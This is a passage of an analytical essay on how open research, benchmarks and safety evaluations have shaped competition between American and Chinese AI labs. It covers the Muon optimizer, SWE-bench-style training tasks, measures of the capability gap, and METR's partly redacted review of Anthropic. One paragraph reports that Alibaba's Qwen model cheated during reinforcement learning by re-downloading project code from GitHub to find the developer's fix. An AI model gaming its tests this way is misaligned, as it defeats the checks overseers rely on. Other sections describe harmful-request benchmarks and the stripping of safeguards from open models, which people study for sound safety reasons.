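Others could also have made Moonshot's changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other people working on Muon had added weight decay and discussed the step-size problem at about the same time. There also seems to have been more than one way to get similar gains. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) argues that random or even inverted strengths work just as well as equal ones.

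However, similar good ideas had gone unused for years. Researchers published a related method in 2015, and another group tried one in 2022 that lost to a well-tuned standard optimizer in the group's own best experiment. Shampoo had been available for six years without replacing AdamW. The speedrun added a small, fast recipe and a convincing test, and without them Moonshot would have had less reason to risk an expensive training run on a new optimizer.

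A reasonable guess is that secrecy would have delayed Muon, or an optimizer about as good, by six to eighteen months in China. The delay would have been closer to six months if someone had quickly followed up Bernstein and Newhouse's paper, and closer to eighteen if the result had remained one of many unproven optimizers until a large laboratory happened to test it.

Kimi K2 would probably have been delayed by less. Moonshot could have trained it with AdamW, and DeepSeek-V3 shows that a Chinese laboratory could build a strong model without Muon. If the 52% figure holds at that scale, reaching the same quality would have required nearly twice as much computation in pre-training. On the same chips, the run would have taken almost twice as long, probably delaying the model by months. Moonshot might instead have settled for a smaller model or less training.

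That saving matters more to a company that is short of chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export limits. Halving the computation partly offsets those limits. But Muon also halves the computation for American laboratories, which have more chips. If both sides adopt it, Chinese laboratories reach any given level of capability sooner than they otherwise would, but American laboratories can still train larger models.

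Secrecy would also have hurt the contest. Muon's author list was international, and the contributors collaborated mainly through public code and posts. Vlado Boza found that Muon does better when it treats three parts of the attention weights separately. Jiacheng You and Bernstein independently found a way to do the repeated multiplication with up to a third less work, and Franz Cesista tested it and added it to the speedrun. Yuchen Jin tried Muon on larger models and paid for most of the computing. A closed American team might have made the same discoveries, but it would have needed to recruit these people first. It would also have had to test at its own expense whether Muon worked on a model with a trillion parameters, which Moonshot did and reported publicly.

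## Coding and reasoning benchmarks as training material for Chinese models

Muon cut the cost of pre-training, but much of the recent progress in coding and reasoning comes from a later stage, in which the model practises tasks that a computer can check. A laboratory can train its model on a public benchmark of such tasks or copy the benchmark's design to make more of them.

### How a test becomes a training environment

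SWE-bench, published in October 2023 by researchers mainly at Princeton University, tests whether an AI can repair real software. *SWE-bench* (2023) describes 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each is based on a fault that someone reported and a developer fixed. The AI gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own fix. Claude 2, the best model tested in 2023, solved 1.96% of the problems.

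According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the SWE-bench researchers used only repairs where the developer had also changed the project's tests. They kept a problem only if those tests failed before the repair and passed after it. A computer can therefore judge any new repair by running the tests, even if the repair looks nothing like the developer's.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by using the same parts in a loop. The model gets a task and works on it by reading files, editing code and running commands. The computer then runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The model tries the same task several times, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

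Zhipu's version, described in *GLM-5*, compares each attempt with the average attempt at the same task:

weight of attempt i = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the result of the attempt and r̄ is the average result. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. A laboratory therefore needs many tasks that its model solves only some of the time.

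SWE-bench is too small to train on, and a laboratory that trained on it could no longer use it as a test. Other researchers therefore built separate collections with the same design. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presented 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects that SWE-bench does not use. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius automated the process and collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) added 19 programming languages and raised the total to 32,079 tasks, plus over 120,000 more that users have to set up themselves.

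Chinese companies contributed too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published the benchmark *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages, along with 4,723 training tasks and the software that produced them.

Such collections need cleaning before use. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cuts the 21,336 SWE-rebench tasks to 7,249 by dropping those with unclear descriptions, repairs of 500 lines or more, or tests that gave different results over 50 runs. These criteria are public, so a rival can avoid some of the trial and error as well as the work of collecting tasks.

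### What the Chinese laboratories trained on

Alibaba's Qwen team built about 800,000 coding tasks from four open datasets, according to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The datasets were SWE-smith, SWE-Flow, SWE-rebench and ByteDance's training tasks. SWE-smith came from some of the researchers behind SWE-bench. All four already contained software projects that a computer could run and test. The team used software to insert new faults into these projects, and kept a fault only if the existing tests caught it and undoing the change fixed it. The team also trained the model directly on SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench tasks.

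This chain from open benchmark to Chinese model is about as well documented as Muon's. But the Qwen team could also make tasks without the open datasets. It collected code fixes from GitHub, had an AI agent build a working test environment for each, and removed any that overlapped with the benchmarks on which it planned to report results. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that Alibaba's researchers applied this kind of training to their flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The model then solved 75.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty problems.

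Zhipu built more than 10,000 checkable tasks for GLM-5 from real software bugs and command-line work. It took programming puzzles from public datasets and from Codeforces, an international contest site that began in Russia. For mathematics and science, it chose problems that its previous model rarely solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected fixes from GitHub that came with tests and built a system that could run over 10,000 isolated test environments at once.

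The open datasets probably saved these companies a few months of engineering at most. The datasets' raw material is on GitHub, and Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot all collected some of it themselves. Researchers had used program tests as a training signal before SWE-bench existed. SWE-bench mattered more as a convincing example of which tasks to collect and how to check them, and as a score for everyone to try to improve.

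Chinese companies can also buy training material, and closing the open datasets would not stop those purchases. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China found in November that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

Xiaomi's researchers report in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that large-scale training on coding tasks also improved their model's results in mathematics and general reasoning. A dataset of software faults can therefore be strategically useful to a rival with no particular interest in software repair.

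During training, the Qwen team's model also learned to cheat. The team had taken the standard precaution of removing the developer's later fix from each project's stored history, but the model reconnected the project to GitHub or downloaded a fresh copy and looked up the answer. The team then blocked any command that combined a project's address with a download tool, and found no more cheating when it inspected the attempts by hand. It published both the problem and the remedy, so American laboratories that train on GitHub tasks can use them too.

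### What a score passes on by itself

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and more thinking time per question. It withheld the algorithm, the training data and the model's size. It showed users only summaries of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

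A rival could learn from this that the approach worked and what score to aim for, and knowing that made a large difference. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best models improved by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and by 14 points a year afterwards.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Ten weeks is too short to have developed the model from nothing. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. The method compares each attempt with the group average, as in Zhipu's formula.

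DeepSeek had to work out the rest of the method itself. It took its ordinary language model, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it only for correct results in the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can check them. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a small set of readable examples. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through many possible solutions, but gave up on both.

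R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. DeepSeek published its method, including the failed attempts, and released the model's weights under a licence that allows almost any use. It also released six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and trained on R1's output. A Chinese company thus gave American universities and start-ups a working method that OpenAI had withheld from them.

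Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs (distillation), which would be a separate route from benchmarks. The announcement of o1 probably brought R1 forward by some months, because it showed DeepSeek which of its projects deserved more people and chips. Launching o1 quietly would hardly have prevented this, since OpenAI could not sell the model without letting people see how good it was.

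### What developers get from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Kimi K2 came fifth, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. The site turns visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers into ratings. A model rated d points above another should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

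Besides a ranking, a company that hosts its own model gets every question the site's visitors ask it, and so learns what they like to ask. Developers could also enter unreleased versions under code names to see how they performed. In April 2025 Meta advertised the rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 that ranked second on the leaderboard. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

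Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised these arrangements that month in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of about two million of the site's comparisons. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a related automatic test, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

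The site's operators, LMArena, replied that every developer could submit as many versions as it liked, so those who submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. They also objected that a language model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, so the experiment showed nothing about human votes. Their reply answers the charge that the rules were unequal, but it is less convincing on whether the benefits were unequal, because a large company can afford to submit more versions. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 20 points better than it is, on average. More votes after the release reduce that error, but they don't undo any tuning to visitors' preferences.

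The advantages in this dispute went mostly to American companies, especially OpenAI, Google and Meta. Chinese developers receive the questions sent to models they host, and anyone can download the collections of conversations the site has released. These conversations help a model please users but contain little about how to build a better model.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models are in either per cent or months, and those in per cent look small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, measured 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

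A percentage gap between ratings does not mean much. Stanford based this comparison on Chatbot Arena, where the top models have ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. By the formula above, the American model would win about 56% of the votes. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

The American government estimates a much larger gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results.

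CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

The software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which model solved which task. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. It would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. A near tie on Chatbot Arena is compatible with this gap because visitors there mostly ask questions that both models can answer well.

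Other estimates of the lag fall around CAISI's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the lag at three to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

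Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the lag. New models appear every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, one can compare it with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them, and each choice gives a different number of months. The lag can also look different in points and in months, as in Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, which is not a comparison of countries. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been eight points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, but the average lag was four months. The measures can differ because a big leap by a closed model widens the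 gap in points at once, while the gap in months starts small.

Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. Models work on coding tasks through an agent program that lets them open files and run commands. The Qwen team tested several models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, with two such programs. The American model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.6% of the tasks with one and 50.2% with the other, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 46.0% and 32.4%. Most leaderboard readers never see which program was used, but the American lead was 5.6 points with the first and 17.8 with the second.

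### Private tests and inflated scores

A developer can raise its score on a public test without making the model equally better at anything else. It can train on tasks that closely resemble the test, or let the questions slip into the training data. It can also report only the benchmarks on which it does well. A private test prevents most of this. CAISI wrote one called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and the score is the share of hidden checks that the result passes. These are the results from its report on DeepSeek and from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a newer model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai:

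| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 90% | 80% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73% | 41% |

The two Chinese models trail GPT-5.5 by six or seven points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by about 35 on the private PortBench. Training for the public test could explain the difference, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, has almost the same pair of scores, and Opus 4.8 does far worse than GPT-5.5 on PortBench despite beating it on SWE-bench Verified. So PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply. Training to the test probably does inflate Chinese scores, and American ones too, but we can't tell from these figures by how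 much.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are another test whose questions are mostly inaccessible to developers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The organisers keep one set of puzzles off the internet but call it "semi-private" because some outsiders may have seen the tasks. On this set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 46%, Opus 4.6 solved 63% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines, whereas anyone who tests a closed American model has to send the questions to a service they don't control, so if leaks helped any developer, they probably helped an American one.

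*DeepSeek-V4* describes a private test that DeepSeek built by collecting about 200 tasks from the daily work of more than 50 of its engineers and keeping 30. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 67% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%. With 30 tasks, the difference between 67% and 70% is a single task. Opus 4.5 was about five months old by then, so even DeepSeek's own test showed a lag, though a shorter one than CAISI found. DeepSeek's test may favour its own model, just as the American agency's choice of tasks and tools may favour American ones.

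### The newest models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company conceded that the model still trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested only its hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never ran its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. It did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

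Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August and did much better. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. In September an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The House committees concluded that one can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking, though the five-month gap is only slightly shorter. The committees' stronger point is that Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release, whereas anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

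*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This is the best result so far for the view that China has caught up. However, the index draws heavily on public benchmarks, so it measures the abilities that laboratories can most easily train for. Private tests would better show whether the model matches GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar work.

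### What the rankings tell the United States

American policy treats such testing as a way to monitor a rival. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI also assesses the state of international competition. CAISI can test Chinese models thoroughly because their developers publish the weights, which lets it run the models on its own servers, where the developers can't see the questions. The two institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

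This access depends on China, and the House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the United States would lose sight of them, much as Western software makers lost sight of China's best hackers after 2018.

Public benchmarks help both governments. Anyone can run ExploitBench, which comes from Carnegie Mellon University, so Zhipu could advertise its score on an American test and CAISI could test a Chinese model on the same tasks. Chinese developers see only a score from PortBench, but CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of it, which will let others write similar tasks and train on them, as they did with SWE-bench.

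## Safety benchmarks and shared evaluations

The case for openness is unusually strong for safety benchmarks. Their publishers generally want rivals to use them, because a dangerous model can do harm far from the country where it was developed, whereas publishers of a coding benchmark may regret seeing a rival train on it. But safety benchmarks also create a new risk, because a test for hazardous knowledge can itself contain hazardous knowledge.

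### Chinese developers and public safety tests

A typical safety benchmark is a collection of requests that a model should refuse, with a rule for judging the answers. When several developers use the same benchmark, buyers can compare their models and outsiders can repeat the test. A company that would not have paid for its own safety test can download one for free.

The paper DeepSeek posted with its R1 model in January 2025 contained no results from safety tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a safety evaluation to the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. Peer review may well have prompted the addition.

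The long version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with other leading models on six public benchmarks. One of them, BBQ, measures social bias. Another, XSTest, checks, among other things, whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. A third consists of hostile requests that Anthropic collected while looking for weaknesses in its own models, so DeepSeek evaluated R1 partly with an American competitor's data.

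DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models overall but did much worse on HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark by mostly American researchers. HarmBench covers very different harms, including copying copyrighted text, so a low score doesn't show which of them a model handles badly. DeepSeek also reported R1's scores with and without a "risk control system", a separate filter that blocks unsafe requests. The filter made the service significantly safer, and DeepSeek advised other companies offering R1 to add one. But R1's weights are public, so anyone can run the model without the filter.

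Outsiders could check R1 with the same benchmark. Robust Intelligence, a division of the American company Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania gave R1 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and it blocked none of them, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). This doesn't prove that R1 never refuses, because a model that blocked 5% of such requests would still block none in about one of every 13 such tests. The result fits DeepSeek's own finding that HarmBench was R1's weak point.

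In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, a Spanish-led group (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) used its own test of 1,260 automatically generated inputs. The group found that 12% of the DeepSeek model's answers were unsafe, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The DeepSeek model was one of the smaller models trained on R1's output, so the result is weaker evidence about R1 itself.

Chinese researchers have publicly criticised the same models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) introduced CNSafe, a benchmark of 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. It has 100 cases for each of 31 risks and exists in Chinese and English. The researchers also tested two DeepSeek models that work with images on samples from public benchmarks, including I2P, a German collection of prompts that can lead image generators to produce inappropriate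 pictures.

The Chinese standard defines safety differently, though. The first of its five categories is content that violates "core socialist values", so a good score on CNSafe partly reflects political censorship. An American buyer could not treat it as equivalent to one on HarmBench.

Other Chinese institutions have begun to test for more severe dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which sorted leading models into green, yellow and red zones for risks such as hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. No model reached a red zone, but the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also mention safety commitments that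 a think tank under China's industry ministry drafted and 17 companies signed.

Chinese developers do use public safety tests, but it is harder to show that the tests made their models safer. When DeepSeek published R1's weakness on HarmBench in September 2025, the model's weights had already been public for almost eight months. Still, without HarmBench, DeepSeek's customers would have had less warning of the weakness. DeepSeek also gained almost no strategic capability from the benchmark, since a list of requests that a model should refuse teaches a laboratory very little about building a more capable model. At most, it could gain the trust of customers who care about safety.

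### What can leak from tests for dangerous abilities

Tests of what a model could do if someone misused it are more sensitive. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers need both these "dangerous capability" tests and "alignment" tests, which examine whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. The group included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who had good reason to want such tests, but it also described how the tests could spread the abilities they measure.

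Evaluation results can reveal useful information even when the questions stay secret. A report that a model has a new and dangerous capability may encourage governments to invest in weapons or hacking that use it. Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Britain's 1952 test encouraged France in this way, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably did the same for DeepSeek.

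Evaluation datasets are a more direct risk because someone can train a model on them, as Chinese and American laboratories did with tasks modelled on SWE-bench. The other two risks come from testing itself. To find out the most a model can do, testers often have to draw out abilities it doesn't show at first, which researchers call elicitation. Sometimes they also train a model to be dangerous in order to study it. Shevlane and colleagues compare the more ambitious work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous, and say it may need very high security.

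Elicitation can greatly affect how well a model performs. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some tasks if it worked through the steps before answering. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some developers now put the instruction to think step by step into their reasoning models' standard prompts. This harmless technique is useful for evaluation, and it also made models more capable. If a laboratory shared an equally good technique today to help others test for hacking ability, it would also help them build better hacking tools.

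Sharing results among companies can also do harm even if nobody misuses them. A competitor that sees test scores before a release learns that a stronger product is coming and may rush its own. Or it may discover that it is behind and spend less time on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest reporting important alignment problems promptly, with only a high-level description of the training unless the training method is the problem. For dangerous abilities, they suggest setting high thresholds, reporting only that a model has passed one, and withholding the details until release.

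They also have a reason unrelated to rivals for keeping some tests secret. Training on a safety test inflates the score, as it does with coding benchmarks, so a model may pass without being safe. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road. Keeping some questions private therefore keeps the score meaningful as well as protecting the dangerous material.

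### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks when countries such as the United States and China work together on technical safety research. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the country sharing, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

Some safety work also makes models better, so it is hard to avoid advancing capabilities everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers developed the method largely to make AI systems do what people want. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, OpenAI found that people preferred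 the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Publishing that result gave every developer, including those in China, a way to make a much better product.

For anyone who wants to preserve an American lead, this is a strong argument against openness, because the label "safety" is a poor guide to how much a method will help a rival. The usual reply is that the same training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A country that kept such a method to itself would face a rival whose models were weaker but harder to control. Which matters more depends on whether a rival's deliberate use of AI is a greater danger than accidents and criminals. Bucknall and colleagues add that if research strengthens dangerous abilities enough, that may be a reason not to pursue it at all, even alone.

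They then assessed four areas of work against the four risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system, such as how much computing went into it | Unlikely, though formal proofs might reveal unknown properties | Small if both sides already know the facts in question | Inspectors might learn about chips or security in a data centre | A partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
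| Protocols: shared rules and good practice | Unlikely, because they write down existing knowledge | Minimal | Little, if the partners avoid sensitive topics | No access to AI systems, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers for safety research | Possible, because the same tools serve other research | Limited, because all partners can use and watch it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of the computers, or tampering |
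| Evaluations: ways of measuring abilities and safety | Little directly, though a hard test can become a target | Yes, if partners share elicitation techniques | Yes, for tests of hacking, for example | Little for shared question sets, more for joint testing of models |

They judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, mainly because verification and protocols can deal with things both sides already know. They did not advise against cooperating on the other two. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used does not make anyone's models better. Infrastructure is useful for too many other purposes, and a good evaluation may involve secrets about weapons or computer networks.

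The ranking applies to broad areas, and risk varies widely within evaluations. A public set of requests that models should refuse, such as HarmBench, carries little of the risk that puts evaluations in the harder group. Most of that risk comes from elicitation techniques, sensitive subjects and direct access to a partner's models. Bucknall and colleagues see a possible benefit in developers chasing high scores, because a hard safety test could direct that effort towards safety.

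There is also a good argument that secrecy can defeat the purpose of safety work. A Chinese laboratory can't follow an American rule that it isn't allowed to read. An agreement limiting dangerous training runs can work only if both sides trust the tool that checks compliance, and neither will trust a tool that the other built in private. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

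One historical example is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs. It wanted its rival to have them because both sides would gain if the other had fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The example doesn't cover safety measures that would also have improved the weapons, and human feedback in AI is more like those.

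### Keeping dangerous material out of a test

Two benchmarks for hazardous knowledge limit what they reveal in different ways. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024, is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, written by academics and specialist consultants. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what a weapons builder would need, or a step towards it. Experts removed any question they considered too sensitive, and the group also checked for information that American export law controls.

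This filtering makes the benchmark a "proxy". A model that does poorly on questions about related material would probably also do poorly on the dangerous material, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer questions about the published background correctly without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

Because the questions are public, anyone can use WMDP to test methods of making a model forget hazardous knowledge. The researchers behind it proposed one such method, which adjusts the model to minimise

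‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, h is the model's internal response to a text, and h₀ is its response before the adjustment. The direction u is random, c sets how far to push the response in that direction, and α sets the weight on ordinary text. The first term scrambles the model's response to hazardous text, and the second preserves its response to ordinary text.

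When they applied this to Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, its score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge barely changed, from 58.1% to 57.1%. A Chinese developer can run the same procedure on its own model and check the result without asking anyone, which a secret test would prevent.

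The non-profit SecureBio and others published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, including skills that specialists seldom write down. Releasing these questions publicly would have been more dangerous than releasing WMDP, because they deal with solving the problems that stop an experiment from working. The group therefore kept them off the web and shared them only with selected organisations, such as AI developers that want to test their models.

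Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists. This is surprising given how hard Collins found it to learn laser building from documents. The models evidently learned a good deal of practical know-how from text, although answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

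Keeping the questions private also has drawbacks. Outsiders have to trust the group's account of how hard and how fair the questions are, and a developer without access can't test its model before release. Privacy also doesn't prevent the kind of leak that Shevlane and colleagues list first. Anyone could learn from the published result that a commercial chatbot could beat most specialists on such questions. SecureBio's group was probably right to publish it, because governments and AI companies could not have responded to a danger they had not heard of, and malicious users could have tried the chatbot themselves.

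### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

A dispute in late 2026 raised the same problem for a whole company instead of a set of questions. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal results for released and unreleased models, as well as data on computing, staffing and employee surveys. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November.

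METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

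Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

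The public could no longer check the most important conclusions. The published range includes both a negligible speed-up and a near tripling, so readers have to trust METR that the hidden evidence makes a doubling more likely. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for forecasting the next few years. Even full publication would not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine them.

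The information Anthropic protected was probably valuable. METR had seen measurements from both main stages of training, how much computing Anthropic devoted to each area, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor could have used those figures to decide where to put its own chips and staff. Other American companies would have benefited at least as much as Chinese ones, and Anthropic did not mention China in its stated reason. Even the published conclusion is useful to a rival, because it shows that a leading company has roughly doubled its pace, mostly by using AI in its research.

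DARPA required its contest finalists to publish their systems because defenders needed the software. Nobody needs Anthropic's training measurements to protect a hospital or a power grid, so the case for publishing them is much weaker. The public needs a reliable judgement of how fast AI is developing, and METR gave it one without the measurements. Mowshowitz accepted the cuts on similar grounds, as necessary for having a report at all, but wanted Congress to see the full version.

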